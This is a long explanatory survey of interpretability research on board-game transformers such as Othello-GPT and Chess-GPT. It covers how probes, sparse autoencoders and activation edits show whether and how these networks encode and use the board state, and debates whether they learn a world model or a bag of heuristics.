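The relationship between the similarity of two squares' vectors and their distance on the board could come partly from Othello positions themselves, since nearby squares often have related contents. To check, Lee and colleagues kept the same positions but replaced the network's activations with artificial ones, made by adding up a random vector for each square and its content. Distance in rows and columns accounted for 54% of the variation in similarity between square vectors in the real network and 24% in the artificial activations. This dropped to 3% when the positions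 were random as well. So the statistics of the game account for some of the relationship, and the rest comes from the network.

Lee and colleagues claim only that Othello-GPT's 192 directions have the structure their formula describes, not that the model stores squares and contents separately or carries out the formula's multiplication.

### Looking without the answers

All of these probes need a researcher to decide in advance what to look for, and that choice can easily go wrong, as it did with black and white. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations by adding together a few "features" from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for something meaningful. Cao and colleagues used sets of 8,192 features for Othello-GPT's 512 activations.

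Board games are a good test of this method because researchers know what the features ought to include. In 2024, Karvonen and several colleagues used this knowledge to build a set of tests. One of them, coverage, finds the single best predictive feature for each of the 192 facts about what is on a square. The score is the average F1 across all the facts.

In an early report from 2024, Robert Huben and colleagues wrote that sparse autoencoders found "only 9/180 board state features" in Othello-GPT. Later results depend heavily on the type of autoencoder. Cao and colleagues compared eight types, each adjusted to use roughly 180 to 260 features at a time. The F1 scores for reconstructing the board from these features ranged from 0.46 to 0.94.

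Linear probes recover the board from the same network's activations almost perfectly, so the low scores must be failures of the autoencoders. This matters for larger language models, where researchers often have no labels to check against. A network may encode a fact even if an autoencoder finds no feature for it.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, avoid probes for a different reason. They worry that a probe can pick up accidental correlations. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello records and tested whether the models had learned similar things. For each pair, they found a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to the other's and measured how well the two sets lined up. The similarity scores ranged from 69% to 97%. They consider this much stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier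 probing work.

The comparison of the models' activations looks weaker in at least one respect. Each model had been trained on only 20,000 games, and its top predicted move was illegal between 15% and 38% of the time. Models that make so many mistakes can't have learned the rules well, yet their activations still lined up. All the models were given the same moves, and information about those moves, or about how far the game had gone, could account for some of the similarity. The comparison included no untrained models to show how much. The legal-move results are more impressive. With the full set of random games, all seven models had error rates below 0.1%, so the success of Othello-GPT doesn't depend on one particular design.

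### One network, two sets of rules

The networks described so far each learned a single game. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on two games at once to see whether they would develop a separate board representation for each game or share one between them. The networks had the same basic design as Othello-GPT and learned from 20 million random games of each kind, with no label to identify which game each record came from.

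Chawla and colleagues paired ordinary Othello with each of three variants. For each pair, they trained linear probes on the two games separately, then compared the directions the probes found for the same square and content. A similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. They also measured similarity after rotating one game's whole set of directions to match the other's as closely as possible.

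| Variant | How it differs from Othello | Similarity | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Only the two end discs of a trapped line flip | about 0.95 | slightly higher |
| DelFlank | Different starting position; a move must touch a disc of the player's own colour; trapped discs leave the board | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | Same rules, but with the names of the squares scrambled | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
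| Random directions, for comparison | | about 0.03 | 0.68 |

The comparison row matters because a rotation in 512 dimensions can make even random directions look fairly similar. The real pairs still score well above that row. Even without a rotation, the network uses almost the same directions for NoMidFlip as for Othello. Chawla and colleagues also found that they could edit the board in one game using directions from the other game's probe, with nearly the same effect.

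A network trained on both Othello and Iago, which uses unrelated names for the same squares, learned two copies of the same encoding, one a rotated version of the other. Chawla and colleagues found a single rotation that worked across layers. When they gave the network the start of an Othello game and rotated its activations at any layer except the last, it predicted moves in the matching Iago game almost perfectly.

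Sharing causes a problem when the two games' rules differ. When a move traps a line of three discs, all three flip in Othello, but the middle one doesn't in NoMidFlip. The same list of moves can therefore be legal in both games but lead to different boards. The best prediction is then a mixture of the two games' legal moves, weighted by how likely each game is.

The network encodes the board in almost the same way for both games, except where they require different encodings. The more often the two games disagreed about a square, the less similar its probe directions were. In the final layer, the frequency of disagreement accounted for 95% of the variation in similarity between squares. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe could also estimate the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy. In the first four layers, it did no better than a probe that saw only the moves.

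Chawla and colleagues traced this estimate mainly to the MLP in the fourth layer and a single attention head in the fifth. They then pushed the activations of these parts towards one game or the other, using openings legal in both. Before the push, moves legal only in Othello received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one game. This share rose to 68% when they pushed towards Othello and fell to 1% when they pushed towards NoMidFlip.

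When a long list of moves was legal in both Othello and DelFlank, the network largely stopped tracking the DelFlank board. DelFlank allows so many more moves that a random game of it soon includes one that is illegal in Othello. Of 20 million DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to be legal in both games after five moves, and only about 19 after ten. A long list that is legal in both therefore almost certainly comes from an Othello game, so tracking the DelFlank board is of almost no use. On such lists, the probes for the Othello board were about 99% accurate at the fifth layer, while the DelFlank probes, which worked well on ordinary DelFlank games, fell to about 67%.

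## Whether the network uses the board it encodes

In Kenneth Li's parable from The Gradient, the friends who found the birdseed watch the seeds during their next game. The crow nudges a seed to match each move and looks over the pattern before calling out a move of its own. One friend then distracts the crow and rearranges some seeds. When the crow looks back, it calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

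In the story, the crow's calls stand for the legal moves Othello-GPT predicts, and the seeds stand for the board that probes find in its activations. The prank stands for an intervention, in which researchers change the activations partway through a prediction and check whether the predicted moves change to match.

An accurate probe can show that a network encodes the board, but the network might still predict moves by some other method. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites a stricter standard from recent philosophy. Under this standard, a pattern in a network represents a fact only if it helps cause the network's behavior concerning that fact, in a way that explains why the network succeeds at its task. Probing can't establish this, but researchers can do so by changing the encoded board and checking whether the predicted moves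 change to match.

### Changing a disc in Othello-GPT

After the Othello moves f5 and f6, Black's legal moves depend on the colour of the disc on e5. If that disc were black instead of white, Black could no longer play e6 but could play c3 and g7, for five legal moves in all. Li and colleagues tested changes of this kind by keeping the move list the same and editing the network's activations until the output of their two-layer probe changed for one square. They then checked whether the predicted moves matched the legal moves on the altered board.

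The edit is like training a probe in reverse. Li and colleagues kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations x until its answers matched a board of their choice, B′:

x ← x − α ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x

L is the probe's loss with B′ as the correct answer, and α is the step size. Each step moves the activations in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. After several steps, the probe's output includes the new disc.

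Editing the activations at one layer isn't enough. Li and colleagues edited only those at the latest move, so the next layer's attention can still bring in unedited information from earlier moves. In one example, they flipped the encoded disc on c4 and the next layer flipped it back. They therefore repeated the edit after every later layer, and in that example the network soon stopped reversing the change.

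Editing the last five of the eight layers worked best. Starting earlier interfered with layers that hadn't yet built a reliable board. Editing only the deepest layers changed the probe's output but left too few layers to turn the new board into new move predictions. That failure helps rule out that the edit directly raised the scores of certain moves, since such an edit would also have worked at the end of the network.

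To score a case with N legal moves on the altered board, Li and colleagues took the N moves the network rated most probable. They counted the illegal moves on this list and the legal moves missing from it. In the e5 example, an unedited network's top five would be c4, d3, e6, f7 and some move it rated very unlikely. Unless that fifth move was c3 or g7, the score would be four errors, because the list would include two illegal moves and omit two legal ones.

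The experiment covered 1,000 cases with boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 with boards that it can't, such as boards with two disconnected groups of discs. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 in the reachable cases and from 2.59 to 0.06 in the unreachable ones.

Both lists contain N moves, so every illegal move included pushes out a legal one, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of cases had none. The unreachable boards are the stronger test because no legal game leads to them, so the network can't have learned which moves tend to follow them. Its predictions fitted the rules there just as well.

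Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much simpler edit. Their linear probe has a fixed direction v for each fact, such as "e5 is mine", and they added it to the residual stream at every layer:

x ← x + αv

In their tests, the network averaged 2.72 errors without an edit, 0.12 with Li and colleagues' method and 0.10 with simple addition. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction worked about as well, even though an occupied square never becomes empty in a real game.

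The simpler edit is also stronger evidence about what the directions mean. Li and colleagues' method adjusts 512 numbers separately for each position, so it could easily find an odd combination that happens to work. Adding a fixed direction leaves almost no room for this. If the same addition produces the right moves in a thousand different positions, later layers must be using much the same direction as the probe.

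Nanda and colleagues' probes could also identify the discs flipped by the latest move. In another test, they picked one such disc and subtracted its "flipped" direction, leaving the "mine" and "yours" directions unchanged. Errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49 per case, measured against the board on which that disc had not flipped. The network therefore uses this information too, although the edit was less complete.

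Edits can also show which squares matter for a move. Li and colleagues changed one square at a time and measured how far the probability of the network's top move fell. In their examples from the synthetic version, trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. Those squares held the opposing discs to be trapped and the player's own disc at the far end of the line. When a move trapped discs in two directions, breaking one line didn't make the network rule it out, which is correct because the other line still made the move legal. In the championship version, trained on human games, many other squares mattered as well, which makes sense because that network also has to predict which legal move a person would choose.

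### Deleting a chess piece

To test whether Chess-GPT uses the board it encodes, Karvonen deleted pieces from that board. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream at several layers. The pawn was still on c2 in the game record. He then sampled five moves from the edited network's probabilities and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece.

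| Network | Legal on the altered board | Legal on the original board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, unedited | 40.5% | 99.9% |
| 16 layers, edited | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers, unedited | 41.0% | 99.8% |
| 8 layers, edited | 90.4% | 81.8% |

The unedited networks score about 40% on the altered board because some of their moves don't involve the missing piece.

Deleting a piece is an easier test to pass than flipping a disc in Othello. If the edit only made the network less likely to move the deleted pawn, nearly all its other moves would still be legal, so it could score over 90% without using the altered board.

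The last column of the table is evidence against this. In the 16-layer network, 92.0% of the moves after the edit were legal on the altered board but only 85.4% were legal on the original one. So at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only because the piece was gone, and for the 8-layer network the figure is at least 8.6%. In Karvonen's example, the queen moves to c2, where the pawn still stands on the real board, and discouraging pawn moves wouldn't produce that move.

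The edits had side effects. After Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the probe also showed the other pawns less distinctly. When he tried a range of edit strengths in each position, at least one gave legal moves in about 98% of positions. This is an upper bound, since he picked the strength after seeing the result, but it suggests that many of the failures come from crude edits rather than from the network not using the board it encodes.

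In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (*AI*, 2026), Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar ran a similar test on a far larger scale. They trained a 12-layer network on 94 million Lichess games in UCI notation and made nearly 500,000 edits, mostly deletions of the piece the network favored moving and control edits for comparison. Options that were legal on the altered board received 41.0% of the network's probability without an edit and 88.8% with one.

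The controls show that the edit's effect depends on its direction. Adding a random vector of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's direction. Adding the network's own activations from six tokens later in the game, which represent a real position, worked badly. Only 62% of the probability then went to options legal in the later position, and 55% to options legal in the original one.

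One of their examples is more convincing than the averages. After e2e4 d7d5, White's pawn on e4 can capture the pawn on d5, and the network gave the e4 pawn 75.8% of its probability. Davis and colleagues then edited four squares so that Black's pawns stood as if Black had played e7e5 instead. On that board, the e4 pawn is blocked and has nothing to capture. Its probability dropped to almost nothing, and the pawn on d2 received 76%. The edit didn't change e4, so the network stopped favoring that pawn because of where the black pawns stood, which determines whether it can legally move.

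The limits in the paper's title mostly concern sparse autoencoders. Davis and colleagues built two kinds of edit from the features these autoencoders found, and both barely improved on the 41.0% measured with no edit. Yet probes trained on the same features read the board with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 95% for the best direct probes and 78% for probes given only the network's initial token vectors. So a method can recover a fair amount about the board and still be almost useless for changing the network's representation of it.

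If Davis and colleagues had tried only sparse autoencoders, they might have concluded that the network didn't use the board it encodes, but direct probes showed that it did. A successful edit is good evidence that a network uses some information, but an edit can fail simply because the researchers changed the wrong thing.

Activations from different move lists that lead to the same position were more alike than activations from unrelated games, and increasingly so in deeper layers. That would help explain why one direction works across many games. But games that reach the same position usually contain many of the same moves, so some of the similarity could come from the moves themselves.

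### Legal moves that come before the board

If Othello-GPT works out its moves from the board, it should work out the board first. Nanda and colleagues tested this by comparing the earliest layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the network's leading moves were all legal. To get moves from a middle layer, they applied the network's final scoring step to that layer's output.

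Early in a game, the network usually computed the board in a lower layer than the legal moves. From around move 30, it sometimes computed the legal moves first, and this became more common as the game went on. In some late positions, no layer encoded the whole board correctly.

The strictness of the test could explain some of this. A probe that classifies 99.4% of squares correctly, with independent errors, would get all 64 right only about two-thirds of the time. But Nanda and colleagues found a similar pattern when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, and when they checked only a minimum set of squares needed to make each legal move playable.

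Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has a shortcut for the endgame. Late in a game of Othello there are few empty squares, and each is more likely to be a legal move. The network might predict legal moves well by combining whether a square is empty with something simple, such as whether the player's own discs surround it or whether it lies on the edge. The probes also become less accurate late in the game. Nanda and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network doesn't finish computing the board because it has a shortcut, or learned a shortcut because it computes late boards poorly.

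The shortcut, whatever it is, doesn't replace the board. Editing positions after move 30 reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11 per case, about as low as in the main experiment. If the network had finished choosing its moves in the early layers, the edit would have had no effect. It seems more likely that the early layers make a quick guess and the later layers correct it using the board, or that two methods run in parallel and the one that uses the board can override the other.

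Other Othello networks use their boards less consistently. Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits had no effect on one-layer networks, but that larger networks used the board at certain layers and at certain points in the game. Whether a network uses its board may therefore vary between networks, and even between moves in one game.

### Illegal moves despite a correct board

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks and reached a much more negative conclusion, that in most of them the board found by a probe plays no causal role in predicting the next token. They trained one network for each combination of six collections of games, three of them random, and four training methods. One method was ordinary next-token prediction, and another taught the network to spread its probability evenly over all legal options. The other two were these same methods with a board probe trained jointly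 with the network, so that the network's weights also adjusted to make the board easier to read.

Balogh and Jelasity's most direct test compares two gradients with respect to the activations after the last layer. One gives the direction of change in the activations that would most quickly raise the loss on the next token, and the other gives the direction that would most quickly raise the probe's loss on the board. If the move prediction and the probe relied on the same information, one might expect the two gradients to be related. The test measures the cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Averaged over 10,000 games, the cosine was between 0 and 0.034 for every network. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the two tasks use independent parts of the activations.

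Similarly, joint training made the board much easier to read from the network without increasing the share of legal moves. In the network trained on 500,000 random games, the probe's accuracy on squares with pieces rose from 60% to 95%, while the share of legal moves went from 96.3% to 96.1%. With 16 million Lichess games, accuracy rose from 92% to almost 100%, and the share of legal moves stayed at about 99.8%.

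They also looked at individual mistakes, using games in which an opposing program chose its moves to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. When a network made an illegal move, they checked whether the move would have been legal on the probe's board, in which case the network might simply have followed a wrong board. In the ordinary Lichess network, 81% of the illegal moves were also illegal on the probe's board, compared with 98% with joint training. Across all 24 networks, the figure ranged from 43% to 98%. The activations therefore often contained enough information to reject a move that the network made anyway.

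However, an illegal move on a correctly encoded board doesn't prove that the network ignored the board, because legality also depends on the rules. A network could use the correct position of every piece and still fail to work out that moving a knight exposes its king. The early UCI network of Toshniwal and colleagues made this kind of mistake, often failing to deal with checks even though it could locate pieces almost perfectly. Illegal moves also don't show how the network arrives at legal moves, which are far more common.

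The same early study suggests a reason joint training didn't help. Hints about which piece stood where made a big difference with 15,000 training games but hardly any with 200,000, and Balogh and Jelasity's smallest collection has 500,000. With that many games, losing track of pieces may no longer be the main cause of illegal moves, in which case encoding the board more clearly wouldn't prevent them.

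### The layer makes a difference

The edit results conflict less with Balogh and Jelasity's than they seem to, mainly because the two sets of results come from different layers. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the output of the last layer, after which only a weighted sum remains to turn the activations into scores for the next token. If the network needs the board to compute its moves, it has to use the board before that point. Any board information still present in the last layer's output could be accurate and yet have no further effect.

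The two gradients could be at right angles whether the network never used the board or has finished using it, so the gradient test can't distinguish the two cases.

The effect of Karvonen's edits depended on the layer he edited. He deleted pieces from the board encoded in his 8-layer network, editing one layer at a time, and measured how often the network's moves were legal on the altered board. Without an edit, 41.0% of its moves were legal on that board.

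| Layer edited | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Editing the fifth layer alone works almost as well as editing several layers, but editing the last layer is hardly better than doing nothing. Someone who studied only the last layer of Chess-GPT would wrongly conclude that the board the network encodes has no effect on its moves. The very low figures for the first two layers fit Li and colleagues' warning about editing before the network has built a reliable board.

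Probes also read the board most accurately before the last layer, both in Davis and colleagues' network and in the two sizes of Chess-GPT. Accuracy in their network peaked around the seventh and eighth of twelve layers. The later decline is small, so a last-layer probe can still be accurate. The main loss by the last layer is in the encoded board's influence on the moves.

Davis and colleagues' network is also the closest match to Balogh and Jelasity's. Both groups used 12 layers, 768-number vectors, nearly the same vocabulary of squares, and Lichess games. Davis and colleagues had about six times as many games as Balogh and Jelasity's largest collection. It would be strange if one of these networks depended heavily on its board and a near-copy didn't use its board at all. But the amount of training data could matter, and Balogh and Jelasity's other networks learned from different games or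 by different methods.

Balogh and Jelasity also used a single probe for both players' turns and labeled pieces as white or black, whereas Karvonen trained separate probes for each side's moves. If a chess network represents pieces as "mine" and "yours", a single linear probe for white and black would read its board poorly, as happened with Othello-GPT. Joint training might then push the network to build a second board in the required format, and the moves wouldn't improve because the network would keep using the first. This is a guess, but it fits the large gain in probe accuracy and the lack of gain in legal moves.

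The two sides also measured different things. The editing experiments changed the board encoded in the network's activations and tested whether its moves changed to match, mostly in positions where the network was already doing well. Balogh and Jelasity didn't edit the activations, and their evidence about individual moves comes from positions where the network failed. A network that uses the board for most moves but applies the rules to it imperfectly could easily pass the first test and do badly on the second.

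The edits are strong evidence that Othello-GPT and the chess networks of Karvonen and Davis and colleagues use the boards they encode. The evidence is strongest for Othello-GPT, where edits produced the right new moves even on boards that no legal game could reach. It is still unclear whether Balogh and Jelasity's networks use their boards. A natural next step is to edit their middle layers in positions where they play illegal moves. If their moves follow the edited board there too, the networks probably apply the rules wrongly. If the moves don't change, the networks may be choosing them without using the board.

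## How the network computes the board

Othello-GPT has to turn a list of up to 60 moves into a board in only eight layers. An ordinary program would replay the game from the opening position, carrying the updated board forward from each move to the next. A transformer can't do this because of a restriction on how attention moves information.

### Why the network can't replay the game

Beckmann and Queloz explain that an attention head in the third layer can read the residual streams of earlier moves only as they stand at that layer, without anything that deeper layers add. Suppose the board after move 20 is complete at the end of the fifth layer. A board for move 21 that builds on it is then ready at the end of the sixth layer at the earliest, move 22 at the end of the seventh, and move 23 at the end of the eighth, which is the last layer. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the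 board one move at a time would take 60 layers for the longest game, one for each move.

The network therefore has to work out the board almost from scratch after every move, using only partial results from earlier moves. This is hard in Othello because the discs that a move flips depend on who owned them before, which depends on earlier flips. In principle, a network could combine moves in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, processing 60 moves in six rounds because 2⁶ is 64. But the effect of a sequence of moves depends on the board at its start, so each intermediate result would have to cover every board the sequence could start from.

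A disc always has the colour of the last player who placed or flipped it. If the network had a record of which squares each move flipped, it could find a disc's owner by looking up the latest move that affected its square, without going through the disc's whole history. But the network can use this record at later moves only if it is ready in an early layer, before the network has an accurate representation of the board.

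### Networks that carry a state forward

Recurrent networks don't face this restriction, because they keep an internal state and update it after each move. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) compared a transformer with three recent recurrent designs, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet, on 10 million Lichess games. Unlike Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT, these networks were trained to output the full game state after every move: the contents of all 64 squares, whose turn it was, castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. An output counted as exact only if every part was right. The experiment therefore tested what each design can learn to track, not what it would learn from predicting moves.

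| Layers | Transformer, human games | Recurrent networks, human games | Transformer, random games | Recurrent networks, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7% | 41.2–52.0% | 2.6% | 4.1–5.7% |
| 2 | 74.4% | 96.6–99.1% | 8.6% | 33.2–36.2% |
| 4 | 99.86% | 99.85–99.94% | 59.5% | 56.9–70.9% |
| 6 | 99.96% | 99.95–99.99% | 72.9% | 61.2–81.1% |

The deeper networks were also wider, growing from about 3 million parameters to about 40 million, so the gains may not come from depth alone.

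With one or two layers, the recurrent networks tracked human games much better than the transformer. The transformer did about as well as they did once both had four layers, even though the games averaged 69 moves. A transformer can evidently track a game without replaying it, at least when the game is like those it was trained on.

Every network did much worse on the random games, which averaged 328 moves. For the six-layer networks, game length caused most of the drop. When Walker and Lyons cut the random games to human lengths, all four designs got between 96.6% and 99.0% of states exactly right. A network that carries a state forward can still do badly on long games. The six-layer Gated DeltaNet, for example, came second on the shortened games but last on the full-length ones.

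How the network updates its state also matters. These recurrent networks multiply their state by a matrix that depends on the latest move. A diagonal matrix can only rescale each number in the state separately, whereas a fuller matrix can mix the numbers, which suits a game where a piece leaves one square and appears on another. On the shortened random games, restricting SLiCE to a diagonal matrix lowered its score by 5 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model's size, though the restricted version also had fewer parameters.

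### Marking the filled squares

The easiest part of the board for Othello-GPT to compute is which squares are filled, because a filled square stays filled for the rest of the game. The model computes this almost entirely in its first layer. Nanda and colleagues' probe distinguished empty squares from filled ones with 76.8% accuracy at the start of the residual stream, where only the latest move is available, and 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention.

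The attention heads broadcast each move to later positions. When a head copies the move a4 forward, it adds a vector to the later residual streams that points roughly opposite to the probe's "a4 is empty" direction. Across the 60 playable squares, the cosine between the two directions averaged −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite.

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces this step through individual heads and neurons. One head mainly carries the previous move, and another the move before that. Others attend to every second move, so they gather all the earlier moves by one player. Neurons in the first MLP handle the latest move instead. Each playable square has one neuron that becomes active only when a player has just taken that square. The author checked these neurons by hand in 20 games. The evidence for the heads is firm only for the last two moves, and the paper extrapolates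 its account of older moves from where the other heads attend.

### Working out who owns a disc

Nanda and colleagues also found heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves or only to the opponent's. This fits the network's encoding of discs as "mine" and "yours", since such a head can collect one side's moves without the network having to compute whether that side is Black or White.

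A disc may have been flipped since it was placed, so the network also needs information about flips. The probe for discs flipped by the latest move reaches an F1 score of 75% after the first layer, 92% after the third and 97% after the sixth. Over the same layers, the accuracy of the board probe rises from 91% to 97% to 99%. The network could use the roughly correct flip record in its early layers when processing later moves, and Nanda and colleagues call this record a hint about how the network computes the board.

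*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* follows one small piece of this computation from start to finish. It concerns the squares a4, b4, c4 and d4, which run inward from the edge of the board. In one game, a player took a4 on the sixth move. After the first layer, the probe rated c4 about equally likely to be "mine" or "yours". After the second, it gave the correct answer, "yours". The change came partly from the following steps:

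1. The first-layer neuron for a4 becomes active, because a player has just taken that square.
2. Three first-layer attention heads carry forward the information that b4 is filled. If b4 is still empty, another first-layer neuron becomes active and blocks the next step.
3. Otherwise, a neuron in the second layer becomes active and pushes the encoding of b4, c4 and d4 towards "yours".

The network also blocks the last step when c4 is empty, but the author didn't trace how. It doesn't need to check d4, because d4 is a centre square and is never empty. The full rule is that if the opponent has just played a4, and b4 and c4 are filled, then b4, c4 and d4 belong to the opponent.

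This rule is often right, because a disc on a4 can trap discs along that row. But the move might instead have flipped discs along the edge or on a diagonal, leaving b4 or c4 with the other player. In 50 test games, the second-layer neuron correctly stayed inactive in the six games where b4 or c4 was empty. It misfired in seven games where at least one of those squares was "mine". If a player took a4 in all 50 games, the rule was right in 37 of the 44 cases where it applied.

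In the seven games where the rule was wrong, the encoded board still became correct somewhere between the second and fifth layers, so other parts of the network must have outweighed the rule. Even in the game where the author first found it, the rule accounted for only 20–25% of the change in c4. Two more neurons in the same layer, which also push several squares in that line towards "yours", supplied about another 30% of that layer's effect.

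### From lines of discs to legal moves

Once the network has a board, it needs to find the legal moves. Write s for a square and s + d for the next square from s in direction d. A move to s is legal if, for some direction d and some number n of trapped discs,

empty(s) AND yours(s + d) AND … AND yours(s + nd) AND mine(s + (n+1)d)

Each combination of square, direction and number gives one pattern that makes a move legal. In 2024, a team in a research training programme run by Neel Nanda looked for neurons that detect these patterns. They found 610 with an F1 score above 0.99 on 60,000 boards. Each of these neurons responds to one or more patterns that all make the same move legal.

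The team counted 1,036 patterns. Neurons in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers covered 75.2% of them with an F1 score above 0.99, and 90.6% with a score above 0.9. These percentages probably understate the coverage, because the total includes 76 patterns for the four centre squares, where nobody can play. If the team divided by the full total, the neurons covered about 81% of the other 960 patterns at the stricter threshold and 98% at the looser one.

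Switching off the pattern neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of other squares by only 0.03%. The effect is small, so other parts of the network probably promote the same moves. In the last layer, switching off pattern neurons raised the probability of the matching move by 15%. The team suspects that these neurons even out the probabilities, which in random games should be the same for every legal move, however many patterns support it.

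*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extends this search with decision trees. A decision tree predicts a neuron's activity from a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether d1 is "yours". Trees limited to four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. Some of the other neurons may need more than four questions, since a line with three trapped discs involves five squares.

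A causal test also supports the trees. The researchers chose two patterns that make the same move legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row, and switched off the neurons whose trees matched the first pattern. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move then lost more than 99% of its probability in 7.7% of positions with only the first pattern and 0.76% of positions with only the second.

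That tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what the trees describe. But in about two-thirds of the first group, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability. The researchers conclude that the network has other ways of predicting these moves that their method misses.

### The case for a bag of heuristics

The 2024 team's best guess was that Othello-GPT had learned "a bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each deal with a small part of the board. They couldn't rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside these rules, but they found no sign of one.

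Several other observations fit this view. The encoding of a square often swings towards one answer and back from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network were summing the outputs of many fallible rules. Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves so far, which helps predict legal moves because edge and corner squares are much more likely to be legal late in the game, and nobody can play in a corner in the first few moves. The bag of heuristics would also explain why a network with 25 million parameters still makes occasional mistakes that a very short program would avoid. The team added that the network may rely on separate rules because it is so large, since a smaller network would have less room for them and might have to find something more general.

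Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) offers some evidence to the contrary. Maar describes rules for flips that all have the same form. Each applies when a certain number of "mine" discs need to flip in a given direction before the line reaches a particular "yours" disc. This is Othello's flipping rule applied to one place on the board, whereas the a4 rule leaves out the disc at the far end of the line. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* also credits Maar with finding "flip" circuits that operate across the whole board and carry changes of ownership forward to later moves. The decision trees in that paper can't capture such circuits, so counting rule-like neurons may make the network look more fragmented than it is.

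Cao and colleagues measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves at each stage of the game, averaged over 1,000 games. The total rises as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is consistent with the network's top choice very rarely being illegal, because the illegal moves can share that 7.1% without any of them ranking first.

Fallible rules would produce an increase like this, since a late board has a longer history of flips and the probes also read it less accurately. Unrecorded passes could contribute too, because a head that attends to every second move would collect the wrong player's moves after a pass. But any approximate method would probably get worse over a long game, so the increase is stronger evidence against exact replay than for a bag of heuristics.

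Cao and colleagues also found that illegal moves disturb the network's later activations. They again swapped illegal moves into games, and measured the distance between the activations at one move and the next. This distance tended to shrink after an illegal move. A score based on the change ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For moves to an empty square that outflanked nothing, the figure was 76%. The network therefore does more than record the square of each move, although the scores for legal and illegal moves overlap a great deal.

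### Why the network encodes squares it doesn't need yet

Training penalizes only bad predictions of the next move. Yet the network also encodes discs that have no bearing on that move, such as one in a filled corner that lies on no line the next player could use. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, distinguish three ways in which training can lead a network to encode a fact at a given position:

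- **Direct learning:** the fact helps predict the very next token.
- **Pre-caching:** the fact helps at later positions, whose attention heads can read it.
- **Circuit sharing:** the fact helps at other positions, and the network uses the same weights everywhere, so it computes the fact here too.

Pre-caching matters particularly for a network that can't replay the game, because each new board depends on partial results the network prepared at earlier moves. A method called myopic training stops an error at one position from adjusting what the network computes at any other, so training never rewards preparing information for later moves.

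Rofin and colleagues tried myopic training on small artificial tasks and on children's stories. In one task, a two-layer network had to find which tokens most often followed the letter A. The solution requires the first layer to mark each token that follows an A so that the second layer can count them. Myopic networks couldn't learn this solution. On the stories, myopic networks had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary networks, but probes could read a sentence's grammar about equally well from both.

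For Othello, they instead trained a network twice, with the same data in the same order. During the second run, they measured at each step how much each of the three influences moved the encoding of a square towards its final form. Direct learning helped with squares that affected the next legal moves and had no clear effect on the others. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both helped with those other squares. Probes could read them, but less accurately than the squares that affected the next legal moves, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

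The result explains why a network trained on single moves ends up representing something close to a full board. A myopic version of Othello-GPT would be a more direct test. It should track flips badly if the original network depends on partial results from earlier moves.

### Whether many local rules can be a world model

The phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests that the network has missed the real rules of the game. But a computation that runs in parallel can look like a bag of unrelated checks even when it is exact. Addition is a good example. People add from right to left, carrying as they go. A fast circuit for adding binary numbers a and b works out all the carries at once. There is a carry into place i if, for some lower place j,

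a(j) AND b(j) AND [a(k) OR b(k) for every place k between j and i]

The circuit always adds correctly, but it has a separate check for each pair of digit places and no step that looks like carrying. The condition it checks resembles the one for a legal Othello move, because both require something at the far end of a line and an unbroken run in between.

This reply works well for the pattern neurons. Together they come close to the exact rule for legal moves, written out once for each pattern, and it is hard to see how eight layers could apply that rule to the whole board without many separate checks. The reply works less well for the a4 rule, which is sometimes wrong and so would not be part of any exact statement of Othello's rules, however long.

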